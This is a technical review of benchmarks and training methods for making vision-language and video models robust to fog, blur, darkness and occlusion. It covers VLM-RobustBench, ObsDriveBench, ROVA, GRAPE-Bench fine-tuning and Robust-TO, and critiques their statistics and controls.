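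Better questions would solve this more reliably than a better formula. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) proposes separating the questions that a language model can answer from the text alone, so that the rest can test understanding of the video's content and its changes over time. Measuring the effect of fog on only the remaining questions would make the drop in score easier to interpret.

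### The same control in video

Video researchers have known about this problem for some time. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues cited earlier work in which models answered many questions correctly with an irrelevant video or none. They also found that models were sensitive to rephrased questions but barely affected by shuffled frames.

Newer models rely on the video much more when the questions require it. On ClueProbe's answerable questions, ten models scored between 83% and 98% with the video and between 24% and 42% without it. On 178 of these questions, no model answered correctly without the video, but accuracy with it was still 75% to 97%. DriveBench's result therefore describes its own questions and an older group of models, and does not show that vision-language models in general ignore visual input.

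The no-picture control also works for video, but video tests need a single-frame control as well. Xiao and colleagues note earlier findings that one frame is enough for many questions. If a model can answer from any clear frame, an obstruction that hides half the clip may not lower its score, so a small drop would be weak evidence that the model can follow events through the obstruction.

### Three strengths of the same perturbation

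VLM-RobustBench, the still-image study by Saxena and colleagues, applies 42 kinds of perturbation at low, mid and high severity. Seven others, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The questions are sampled from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and MMMU-Pro, a set of specialist problems with ten options each. The table covers nine models answering without written reasoning. The mean drops are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

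| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 869 | 532 |
| Clean accuracy | 85–91% | 31–42% |
| Accuracy without the image | 38–45% | 20–27% |
| Mean gain from the image | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Mean drop at low, mid and high severity | 0.7, 1.9 and 4.6 points | 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 points |
| Mean share of the image's gain lost | 1.6%, 4.0% and 9.7% | 2.7%, 6.3% and 13.0% |
| Each model's largest drop | 26–34 points | 6–15 points |

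The models lost fewer points on MMMU-Pro, where the image contributes much less to the answers, but they lost a larger share of the points that the image added over the no-image score. The smaller drop is therefore not evidence that hard reasoning questions protect a model from bad pictures.

Upsampling, which enlarges the image sixfold, caused the largest drop on MMBench for all nine models. Enlarging an image should not remove evidence, but the paper does not explain whether the software then crops the result to the original size, which would leave only a thirty-sixth of the scene. If it does, missing evidence could explain much of the drop. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be how the models process unusually large or smooth images. Elastic distortion, which bends the image as if it were printed on rubber, usually caused the second-largest drop, at 23 to 29 points.

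On MMBench, fog, rain, snow and darkness were not among the five most harmful high-severity perturbations for any model, but covering the centre of the image was for three models. The paper gives a mean drop of 1.6 points over nine models for the darkest setting but 4.0 points for the three Qwen3-VL models alone, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

The on-or-off changes did more harm than one might expect from such simple edits. On MMBench, turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of these losses may not be errors of perception. Mirroring swaps left and right, so the reference answer to a question about position can become wrong. Inverting the colours affects a question about a red object, because the object is no longer red.

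Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity only weakly predicts difficulty. In their most striking example, mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels like frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points, more than most perturbations did at high severity. But this example compares different effects, and severity labels are no more comparable between effects here than in the video benchmarks.

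Within one kind of perturbation, stronger settings usually did more harm, as the rising averages in the table show. However, a milder setting did more harm than the next stronger one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If severity made no difference, the three drops would be in random order, and about five in six cases would break the expected pattern.

Many of the exceptions on MMMU-Pro are probably noise. The mean drop grew by only 0.5 points (about three of 532 answers) from low to mid severity and 0.8 points (about four answers) from mid to high. With so few questions, the sampling error on a typical drop is about 0.9 points, larger than either step. Saxena and colleagues argue that the exceptions reflect real behaviour because their software produces the same perturbed image every time. That removes chance from the perturbation but not from the choice of questions, so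 another sample of 532 could put the three severities in a different order.

Glass blur is a more convincing exception. Its mildest setting did more harm than its strongest in all four model families. For Qwen3-VL, the drop shrank from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1 as severity rose. The only setting listed for this effect is the width of a smoothing filter, so the stronger versions may smooth out some of the scrambling.

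Saxena and colleagues presented the published version of the study at the ICML conference in 2026. It covers 15 models, including the commercial GPT-5.4-mini, and has the same main findings.

Video tests should vary severity in the same way, but models may fail at different severities on video than on still images, because a video can show the same object in several frames. Obstructions in video vary in duration as well as size. One that covers a quarter of the view for two seconds may do less harm than a small smear that stays over a traffic light for the whole clip, so a single severity scale would not capture both size and duration.

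### Gains from degraded pictures

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that degrading images sometimes appeared to help models, which should never happen if the models depended on clear images. They tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on images with added noise, blur, snow or fog. The table gives some of their results, in per cent. MathVista consists of mathematical problems with pictures, ScienceQA of school science questions, and TextVQA of questions that require reading text in a photograph.

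| Model and test | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, MathVista | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, MathVista | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, MathVista | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, ScienceQA with images | 71.3 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, TextVQA | 63.8 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
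| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, TextVQA | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.4 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

Most of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. The ScienceQA percentages are consistent with a set of 2,017 questions, on which LLaVA-1.6's average gain of 0.35 points amounts to seven more correct answers. The MathVista scores are consistent with a set of 1,000 questions, on which a score of 23% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. LLaVA-1.5's gains on MathVista range from 0.8 to 1.5 points.

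LLaVA-1.5 improved on MathVista under all five perturbations, but this may not be a consistent effect, because all five comparisons use the same clean score. If that score happened to be ten answers too low, every perturbation would seem to help. Similarly, in VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B beat its clean score on MMMU-Pro in 74% of the 133 settings, but the average gain was only half a point, or fewer than three questions. Saxena and colleagues caution that gains below half a point may be noise.

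LLaVA-1.6's gain of 4.2 points in fog is harder to dismiss. If fog switched a fifth of the model's answers between right and wrong, the gain would be about three standard errors. But it is the largest percentage-point gain among dozens of comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. Repeating the test on new questions would show whether the gain holds.

Xing and colleagues suggest that degradation makes a model concentrate on the important parts of a picture. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5's attention became more concentrated as severity increased. But attention can also be concentrated when the answer is wrong, so this result does not show that concentration caused the gains.

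The paradox disappeared when the answer depended on fine detail. All three models lost accuracy on TextVQA under every perturbation, and Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the three on MathVista and TextVQA, lost accuracy or stayed the same on both. The gains came mainly from the two older LLaVA models on reasoning tests. Testing the LLaVA models without images would show whether the images were helping them much.

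The study also tested repairing the pictures before giving them to the models, but some of those results look faulty. Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's image questions after every kind of repair, compared with at least 75% on the unrepaired pictures. An error in running or scoring the test is a more likely cause than the repairs themselves.

### Recognising what cannot be seen

A model that detected bad visibility could give a warning instead of a guess. Xie and colleagues found that models can often detect a perturbation when asked. Qwen2-VL 7B identified the type of weather effect 77% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 13B 62%. Yet LLaVA-1.5 13B kept answering "going ahead" to questions about movement under every perturbation, so it could recognise snow and still give an answer that didn't depend on the picture.

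When the perturbation was mentioned in the question, models began to reply that they could not tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6 points in rain, 9 in fog and 13 in the dark. The models may have reassessed the image or merely relied on the question's description of it. Mentioning fog in a question about a clear image would distinguish between these explanations.

These perturbations were artificial, whereas *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings made in real rain, sleet, snow and fog, as well as in normal conditions. It has about 1,300 scenes and more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions. The models receive a camera image and overhead maps drawn from radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Some questions are about whether a sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. Others are about which object or area is risky, or what the car should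 do when its view is poor.

| Model | What a sensor can observe | What is risky | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.5% | 68.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 53.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.3% | 55.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 34.2% | 60.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.5% | 55.1% | 99.5% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models do not fully understand what is risky but know they should be careful. The second claim may be too generous, because a model can choose the most cautious option from its wording without detecting the weather. Qwen3-VL 8B chose correctly 99.5% of the time but did very badly at judging what the sensors could observe. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score for cautious actions stayed between 93.6% and 94.7% across five combinations of sensor images. Testing the models without any sensor images would show whether these questions require them.

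The poor scores on visibility are better evidence. However, AI models drafted the visibility labels and Gemini-3.1-Pro refined them before people checked the finished questions, so Gemini's lead may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier judgements. For the camera alone, Gemini scored 63.8% and GPT-5 scored 48.8%, so trouble reading radar and lidar maps does not explain all the errors.

Bad weather did not consistently make visibility harder to judge. Yan and colleagues report a clear gap between normal and bad weather, but Gemini scored 56.2% in normal conditions and 57.4% in fog, while GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal conditions and 53.6% in sleet. The scenes also differed between weather conditions, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of weather.

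ClueProbe found a similar weakness in video. When not invited to decline, the two commercial models it tested refused 43% and 73% of questions about blank videos, but only 27% and 40% of questions whose answers were missing from a natural video. The models can apparently detect a failed camera more easily than a working camera that has not captured the answer. A blank-video test would therefore overstate how often a model declines to answer a question about a pedestrian hidden by fog.

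Single-image labels are not enough to judge such warnings in video. A pedestrian who is invisible in one frame may have been clearly visible a second earlier, and a model that uses the earlier frame should answer instead of declining. A video version of ObsDriveBench would have to label what the whole clip shows about each object, as well as what each frame shows.

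## Training on perturbed video

When a model answers wrongly in fog although the evidence is still visible, an obvious remedy is to train it on foggy video. Two of the benchmark teams tried this in 2026. In March, Yangfan He and colleagues published a training method called ROVA together with PVRBench. In November, Jinxi He and colleagues trained a model on GRAPE-Bench's synthetic questions and tested it on real driving footage. Both teams report gains, but accuracy can rise because the model handles perturbed frames better or because it has been trained on similar questions. Separating these effects requires a second training run on the same questions with clean video.

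### How ROVA pairs and sorts its videos

ROVA (Robust Video Alignment) gives the model a clean and a perturbed version of each training video, with the same question. The perturbed version has shuffled frames and an effect from one of PVRBench's four families. The model answers the question for both versions and earns a reward when the two outputs agree. The clean output serves as a fixed reference, so training does not push it towards the perturbed one. Otherwise, the model could reach agreement by answering the clean video as badly as the perturbed one.

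The training set has 32,500 examples, mainly of outdoor scenes, from the data used to train Video-R1, one of the models tested on PVRBench. The model being trained first learns from 6,500 worked examples. The other 26,000 are used for reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives rewards.

The model sorts the samples during training. A sample is easy if the model answers both versions correctly and consistently, and training skips it if the model's confidence is above 0.8. A sample is difficult if the answers are wrong or very different, and it goes into a buffer. All other samples are informative, and the model trains on them immediately, along with easy samples whose confidence is 0.8 or lower.

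The buffer holds up to 1,000 difficult samples. It stores only each sample's perturbation settings, which the software uses to recreate the video. Every 50 steps, the current model reassesses the samples. About 18% have become informative and go into training, while others leave the buffer because they have become easy or have stayed difficult through too many reassessments. Over 300 steps, the share of new samples skipped as easy rose from 2% to 10%, and the share set aside as difficult fell from 12% to 4%.

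The paper's appendix instead describes the sorting as a check of answerability, in which the model receives only the perturbed video and the sample goes into the buffer if the model judges the question unanswerable. The difference matters because rewarding agreement on a clip that no longer shows the evidence would teach the model to guess confidently. The model may also judge answerability poorly, since Qwen3-VL-8B rarely declined to answer unanswerable questions in ClueProbe.

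Stronger perturbations made training less effective. After one pass through the data, accuracy on PVRBench's validation questions was 40.2% at a perturbation strength of 0.5, 39.1% at 0.7 and 36.8% at 0.9. He et al. chose 0.7 as the best balance, although 0.5 gave higher accuracy in this test.

### Computing one reward

The total reward for a pair of outputs is

*R* = format + correctness + 0.3 · reasoning agreement + 0.7 · answer agreement

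The format score is 1 if the output contains reasoning followed by an answer in the required layout, and the correctness score is 1 if the answer matches the reference. GPT-4o scores reasoning agreement as 0, 0.5 or 1 and answer agreement as 0 or 1. Answer agreement carries more weight because sound reasoning can differ in wording or order.

Suppose the right answer to a drone question is "go ahead". On the clean video, the model reasons in the required layout and answers correctly, which earns 1 point each. In fog it gives the same answer, which earns 0.7, but its reasoning leaves out an important landmark. GPT-4o scores that reasoning 0.5, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is 2.85 out of 3.

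GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares this total with the totals for other attempts at the same question. ROVA samples eight, and each one's advantage is

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two pairs receive a reward of 2.85 and the other six receive 2, the mean is 2.21 and the standard deviation is 0.37. The two better pairs have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If all eight pairs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is a good reason to skip questions it has mastered.

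The reward does not always favour correct answers. If the model gives the same wrong answer with the same reasoning on the clean and foggy videos, it earns 1 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2. A pair with a correct clean answer and a completely different foggy one also earns 2. He and colleagues tried a reward that counts agreement only when the clean answer is right, and otherwise steers the model towards a correct attempt. Accuracy on perturbed video was 46% with this change and 47% without it, so the flaw seems to matter little.

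The paper is also unclear about whether training adjusts the model through its output on the clean video or on the perturbed video. The text describes using the perturbed output, but the published procedure checks format and correctness on the clean output, and the training formula also samples outputs from the clean video. Anyone rebuilding ROVA from the paper would have to choose between these versions.

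GRPO normally gives one reward to a whole output, so a correct observation followed by a bad inference earns no separate credit. *VIDEOP2R* (2026) rewards perception and reasoning separately. He et al. similarly scored agreement on observation, reasoning and decision separately, and accuracy fell from 47% to 45%. But they also replaced GPT-4o with a small text-comparison model, so the separate rewards may not have caused the drop.

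### ROVA's gains on PVRBench

The table gives accuracy before and after ROVA training for the five models that He and colleagues trained.

| Model | Perturbed: before | Perturbed: after | Clean: before | Clean: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33% | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL 13B | 40% | 52% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 45% | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 31% | 40% | 46% | 47% |
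| Embodied-R 7B | 42% | 50% | 54% | 55% |

After training on perturbed video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy gap between clean and perturbed video shrank from 18 points to 6. Its accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points in each of the four perturbation families. It also improved on both source tests, even though the training videos showed mainly outdoor scenes and one test consists of indoor scans.

These results suggest that ROVA did more than give the model practice with questions. Practice should also help with clean video, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 2 points there, compared with 14 on perturbed video. This argument depends on the clean baseline being 51%. The efficiency table gives 43% instead. If that were right, the clean gain would be 10 points, and practice could explain most of it.

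Reasoning-quality scores also rose, from 2.55 to 2.99 out of 5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o gave these scores and had also supplied the agreement rewards in training, so the model might have learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4o scores highly. Training with a smaller Qwen model as the judge gave almost the same results, with 46.7% accuracy and a reasoning score of 2.97. The gain therefore does not depend on using GPT-4o for both jobs, though the two judges may give high scores to the same kind of writing.

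### Perturbations left out of training

In PVRBench, the same kinds of perturbation appear in training and testing, so a model might learn what the simulated fog looks like without becoming more robust in general. To check this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 13B on two of the four perturbation families at a time and tested it on all four. They also trained it with random masks that imitate no real condition. An asterisk marks a family absent from training.

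| Trained on | Clean | Weather | Occlusion | Camera motion | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ROVA training | 53% | 42% | 35% | 39% | 43% |
| Weather and occlusion | 56.5% | 54.2% | 50.4% | 52.9%* | 53.6%* |
| Weather and camera motion | 56.7% | 53.9% | 52.5%* | 53.3% | 52.8%* |
| Occlusion and lighting | 55.9% | 53.2%* | 50.2% | 52.5%* | 54.9% |
| Random fixed shapes | 52.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 45.4% | 47.1% |
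| Random pixels | 51.9% | 46.5% | 44.0% | – | 46.8% |

Leaving a family out of training lowered scores by about 2 points at most. The model that had never trained on occlusion scored 2 points higher on it than the two that had. Training on one family helped with the others, at least within this set of simulated effects.

Training with random masks raised accuracy on perturbed video by 4 to 9 points, roughly two fifths to half of the gain on the families left out. Part of ROVA's benefit therefore comes from training with damaged frames of any kind and does not require realistic rain or shadows. The random-mask models stayed at about 52% on clean video. If they were trained on the same questions as the other models, as the comparison implies, training on those questions was not enough to raise clean accuracy.

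All four families come from the same software, though, and the paper includes no test on real rain or darkness. The studies of GRAPE-Bench, DarkEQA and REVEAL used versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, but He and colleagues list a Qwen3-VL model and a Qwen3 judge with 13 billion each. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the names and sizes of those two models against Qwen's own releases.

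### ROVA's clean-video run and its conflicting scores

He and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they call standard GRPO, on clean video only. This is close to the control needed to answer the question of practice, but the paper reports up to three different accuracies for the same method.

| Training method | Efficiency table | Text discussing that table | Timing table in the appendix |
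|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, clean video only | 45% | – | 33.0% |
| Clean and perturbed pairs, no sorting | 48% | 37% | 36.8% |
| Video-R1 | 49% | 38% | – |
| ROVA | 53% | 47% | 39.1% |

The efficiency and timing tables appear to describe the same runs, because ROVA's 33.6 hours on four processors in one table equal the 134.4 processor-hours in the other. The accuracies may differ because they come from different questions or different stages of training. The 39.1% also appears as a validation score after one pass through the data, so the 47% may come from a longer run. The project website of He and colleagues repeats the efficiency table's scores, which doesn't resolve the conflict. The paper later appeared at ECCV, a computer vision conference, and that version may have corrected some of these figures.

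ROVA beats the clean-only run by 8 points in one table and 6 in the other. Pairing clean and perturbed video accounts for 3 or 4 of those points, and sorting the samples accounts for the rest. The clean-only run's 33.0% is the same as the untrained model's accuracy on perturbed video, so either clean-only training did not improve accuracy or the table repeats the untrained score.

This comparison suggests that perturbed video helped, but ROVA also produced twice as many outputs per question, used about twice the computing time and added rewards for agreement. The paper doesn't state the training data for the clean-only run, so that run may have used different questions. A closer control would pair each clean video with a second clean copy and keep the agreement rewards.

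### Fine-tuning on GRAPE-Bench's synthetic questions

Jinxi He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about GRAPE-Bench's synthetic videos. They held back another 1,599 for validation and testing, and no source video appeared in more than one group. In this experiment, they used the real footage only for testing. About 72% of the synthetic samples show daily life rather than driving.

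The simplest method gives the model the perturbed video, the question and the four options, and trains it to output the correct letter. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log *p*(correct letter)

The loss is 0.51 if the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The method trains small sets of additional weights in the language model, a technique called LoRA, and leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

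A second method trains the model to write up to two sentences of reasoning before its answer. Before this training, the model wrote the reasoning while viewing the clean video, sometimes with the right answer as a hint. He and colleagues kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then trained the model to produce it from the perturbed video.

Both methods raised accuracy on the real footage, as did distillation, a third method that starts from the reasoning-trained model.

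| Qwen3.5-9B | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | L1 | L2 | L3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.7% | 74.9% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Trained on answers | 79.2% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 86.4% | 81.6% | 75.4% | 81.1% |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | 74.6% | 74.6% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| Distillation after reasoning training | 77.2% | 78.9% | 81.7% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 80.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

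Training on answers alone added 4.4 points, or about 75 more correct answers out of 1,716. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong after training, the margin of error would be at least 2.1 points. The result is also an average of three training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained 9B model came within about a point of the untrained 27B version, which scored 82.2%.

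The gain from reasoning training is only 1.4 points and comes from a single run, so it could be chance. He et al. suggest that longer training text makes the correct answer a smaller part of what the model learns from.

### Learning from a teacher that sees the clean video

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. Here, both begin as copies of the reasoning-trained model, but the teacher stays fixed. The student receives the perturbed video and writes an answer. The teacher receives the clean video and the correct answer, and estimates which word should come next at each point in the student's text.

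Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured as

*D* = Σ *p*ₛ · log(*p*ₛ / *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₛ is the student's probability for a possible next word (strictly, a token), *p*ₜ is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the student has written "the traffic light is" while viewing a smeared video, and gives "red" and "green" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher can see the light clearly and gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

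*D* = 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

If the student also moves to 0.9 and 0.1, *D* falls to zero. The full loss averages *D* over the student's text and adds half the ordinary loss for the final answer.

This method corrects the student on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, instead of training it on finished examples. Like ROVA, it uses the model's behaviour on clean video to guide how the model responds to the perturbed version. ROVA gives one total reward for each pair of outputs, whereas the teacher in this method gives feedback on every word.

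Distillation raised accuracy on the real footage from 78.1% to 80.4% when the teacher had both the clean video and the correct answer. Providing the answer was apparently unnecessary, because a student whose teacher had only the clean video scored 80.8%. He and colleagues reported the version with the answer as their main result because it scored slightly higher on the synthetic validation questions (87.5% versus 87.3%).

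It is less clear that the clean video caused the improvement. The student also went through the training questions a second time, and the last part of the loss still trained it on the correct answers. Extra practice is not an obvious explanation, because a second pass lowered accuracy when the model trained on answers alone, but the two methods differ in other ways. Distilling from a teacher that sees the perturbed video would show what the clean view adds. In any case, distillation scored no higher than training on answers alone and took about twice as much computing time.

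### Higher synthetic accuracy, lower real accuracy

Training harder on the synthetic questions sometimes made the model worse on real footage. He et al. varied the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model.

| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Synthetic validation | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 76.7% |
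| 0.0003 | 0.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| 0.0003 | 2 | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 87.3% | 81.8% |

At the higher learning rate, training for two passes over the data instead of half a pass raised accuracy on synthetic video by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on real video by 2.8 points, to below the model's score before training. The model overfitted, learning features of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. These could be the look of the simulated effects, the kinds of scene or the way the questions are written.

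The models in the last two rows differ by 0.1 points on synthetic video, about one question out of 897, but by 6.8 points on real video. A developer with no real footage who chose between them by synthetic accuracy would pick the worse one. A few hundred questions about real footage of bad weather would probably have been enough to reveal a difference that large.

### What caused the gains on real footage

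He and colleagues do not report training a model on the clean copies of GRAPE-Bench's synthetic videos, so the 4.4-point gain could come from learning to interpret degraded frames, from training on this style of question, or from both.

Some of the improvement on the synthetic videos seems to have come from practice, which made the models better at answering GRAPE-Bench questions in general. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.0% on the clean versions of these videos, so if training had only undone the damage from the perturbations, accuracy on perturbed video should have stopped at around 84%. Several trained versions scored more than 87% on the validation questions, although those questions may have been unusually easy.

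The model made most of its gains on L1 and L2 questions within the first 3,000 training questions, about a tenth of the total. This speed also fits the explanation that the model learned what kind of answer each question requires. But it could plausibly have learned to use blurred frames better just as quickly, and its accuracy on L3 questions kept rising for longer.

Training did not change the vision encoder, so any improvement in reading degraded frames must come from how the language model used the encoder's output. Such an improvement would mean that this output already contained some of the evidence before training. REVEAL's tests did not rule this out for fog and darkness.

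In another GRAPE-Bench experiment, He et al. kept all of Qwen3.5-9B fixed and learned two lists of 4,096 numbers to add to the language model's internal vectors for the question text. A single setting controls the balance between the two lists. Moving it from one end to the other raised accuracy on simulated L1 driving questions from 81.4% to 88.4% and lowered it on L3 questions from 69.8% to 64.3%. With 129 questions at each level, those changes amount to only nine and seven answers. On real footage the shifts were smaller, at 2.7 and 1.2 points. Still, the results suggest that a model can do better on basic questions in bad weather without changing how it processes the frames.

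The missing control, a training run on the clean copies, should take about nine hours of processor time, since training on answers took roughly half of distillation's 17.6 hours. If the resulting model also scored about 81% on real footage, the simulated weather and lens effects would have added nothing to ordinary training. If it stayed near 77%, those effects would account for most of the gain. Testing both models on clear driving footage as well would show whether training on perturbed video helps specifically in bad conditions, as ROVA's results suggest it does in simulation.

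## Robust-TO: choosing frames by their visible quality

Training on perturbed video aims to make a model better at using bad frames. Another approach is to leave out the bad frames, which can work if the video also contains good ones. In June 2026, He, Choi and Yoon published Robust-TO, a system that scores each frame for visible defects, keeps the best frames and passes them to specialised tools. Unlike ROVA, which He and Yoon had also worked on, Robust-TO does not train on perturbed video. It beat the other systems in the paper's test on perturbed video, but it had most of that lead on clean video too.

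### The claim about unchanged confidence

He and colleagues argue that video-language models treat every frame as equally reliable, which they call the "Blind Trust Problem". They write that leading models lose 15 to 30 percentage points on perturbed UrbanVideo-Bench clips, while their reported confidence stays largely unchanged.

The paper's own results show smaller losses. The seven models compared with Robust-TO lost between 3.5 and 9.4 points. On PVRBench, the losses ranged from 7 to 18 points. The relative drops in the new tests range from 7% to 35%, so the claim may confuse relative drops with percentage points.

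The Robust-TO paper reports no measurement to support its claim about confidence and instead cites four earlier studies. The closest match is the PVRBench paper, but its "belief" score is GPT-4o's rating of a model's reasoning, not the model's own confidence. The PVRBench paper also tracks a model's confidence during ROVA training, but only on samples the model already found easy, and it does not compare confidence on clean and perturbed video.

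The remaining evidence is one case study, in which an ordinary model puts four landmarks in the wrong order and reports high confidence. The claim is plausible, since models in ClueProbe rarely declined unanswerable questions. But in the still-image study of self-prediction under blur and occlusion, most models overestimated how far their own scores would fall. To test the claim directly, researchers could ask a model for a probability with each answer, on clean and perturbed copies of the same clips, and compare the change in average confidence with the change in accuracy.

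### From frames to an answer

Robust-TO takes one frame per second, up to 32 frames, and works in four steps:

1. Software scores each frame for three defects. The blur score is high when neighbouring pixels differ little, the brightness score when the frame is very dark or very bright, and the occlusion score when few pixels lie on an edge. The software rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 within the video and averages the three to get a defect score, *d*.
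2. It ranks frames by (1 − *d*) × relevance. Relevance is the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the frame and for the question. The model chooses how many frames to keep, from 4 to 12.
3. The model splits the question into smaller ones and sends each to a suitable tool, such as an object detector, a tracker or a text reader.
4. The model sorts the tools' results into high, medium and low reliability and bases its answer on the most reliable.

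Suppose one frame has a defect score *d* of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5. Its reliability (1 − *d*) is 0.8, so its rank score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A second frame is more relevant, at 0.8, but has a defect score of 0.6, so its rank score is only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With the published settings, the second frame would be excluded before ranking, because a frame needs a reliability of at least 0.55 and a relevance of at least 0.30. If its defect score were 0.4, it would pass both thresholds and rank above the first frame, with a score of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

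The model chooses a tool based on the main defect as well as the question. An object detector needs sharp outlines, so for blurred video the model tends to use a written caption of the frame instead. On perturbed video, the average number of detector calls per question fell from 1.42 to 0.87, while caption calls rose from 0.95 to 1.68.

Each tool returns a result with a confidence score, which the system multiplies by the mean reliability of the worst third of the frames that the tool received. If a tool's confidence score is 0.9 and its three frames have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the final confidence is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Using the mean of all three frames would give 0.69, reducing the effect of the least reliable frame. Evidence is rated high if its confidence is at least 0.7 and the defect score is below 0.3, low if its confidence is below 0.3 or the defect score is at least 0.7,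 and medium otherwise.

Captions can apparently never reach the high tier. The main model writes them, and the system applies a function σ to the mean log-probability of their words to get a confidence score. A log-probability is never above zero, so if σ is the usual logistic function, the score is never above 0.5. Blurred video leads the model to rely on captions, so it would yield mostly medium evidence at best.

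Under its instructions, the model should keep medium evidence only if it agrees with a conclusion drawn from high evidence. If there is no high evidence, the model may use low evidence but must note the uncertainty. The instructions do not explain how to treat medium evidence in that situation, which arises in four of the paper's five case studies. In one of these, the question is which object is closest to a refrigerator. The tools estimated that the bin was about 0.3 metres away and the sink about 0.4 metres away, but the model chose the sink because it shares a counter with the refrigerator. This matched the reference answer.

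In the remaining case study, Robust-TO works as intended. The models are asked which vehicle ran a red light and what its number plate was, using dashcam footage with glare, wiper blur and a passing truck. An ordinary model misread the plate from blurred frames, while Robust-TO read it correctly from clearer ones. He and colleagues label the clip as part of UrbanVideo-Bench, but that benchmark consists of drone flights, so the clip may be an illustration rather than a test item.

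The model learns to use the tools through GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that ROVA also uses. It gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. It also receives smaller rewards for getting confident tool results, choosing tools that need little computation, using a suitable number of sub-questions and following the correct output format. Rewarding confidence could teach the model to write captions with higher probability without making them more accurate. He et al. call the confidence scores "calibrated" but do not report how often results with a given score were right.

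### Results on clean and perturbed video

On the four tasks from UrbanVideo-Bench, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, from 57.3% on clean video to 54.3% on perturbed video. The headline figures, 56.4% clean and 54.3% perturbed, show a smaller loss of 2.1 points because the clean average also includes four tasks from VSI-Bench that the perturbed average leaves out.

The table compares systems on the four UrbanVideo-Bench tasks. The perturbed scores are averages over motion blur, noise, glare, occlusion and low light.

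| System | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TO, Qwen3-VL | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 points | 5% |
| Video-R1, Qwen3-VL | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 points | 7% |
| Robust-TO, Qwen2.5-VL | 50.6% | 47.1% | 3.5 points | 7% |
| Video-R1, Qwen2.5-VL | 43.0% | 38.7% | 4.3 points | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 38.1% | 6.2 points | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.2% | 5.2 points | 14% |
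| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 26.9% | 17.5% | 9.4 points | 35% |

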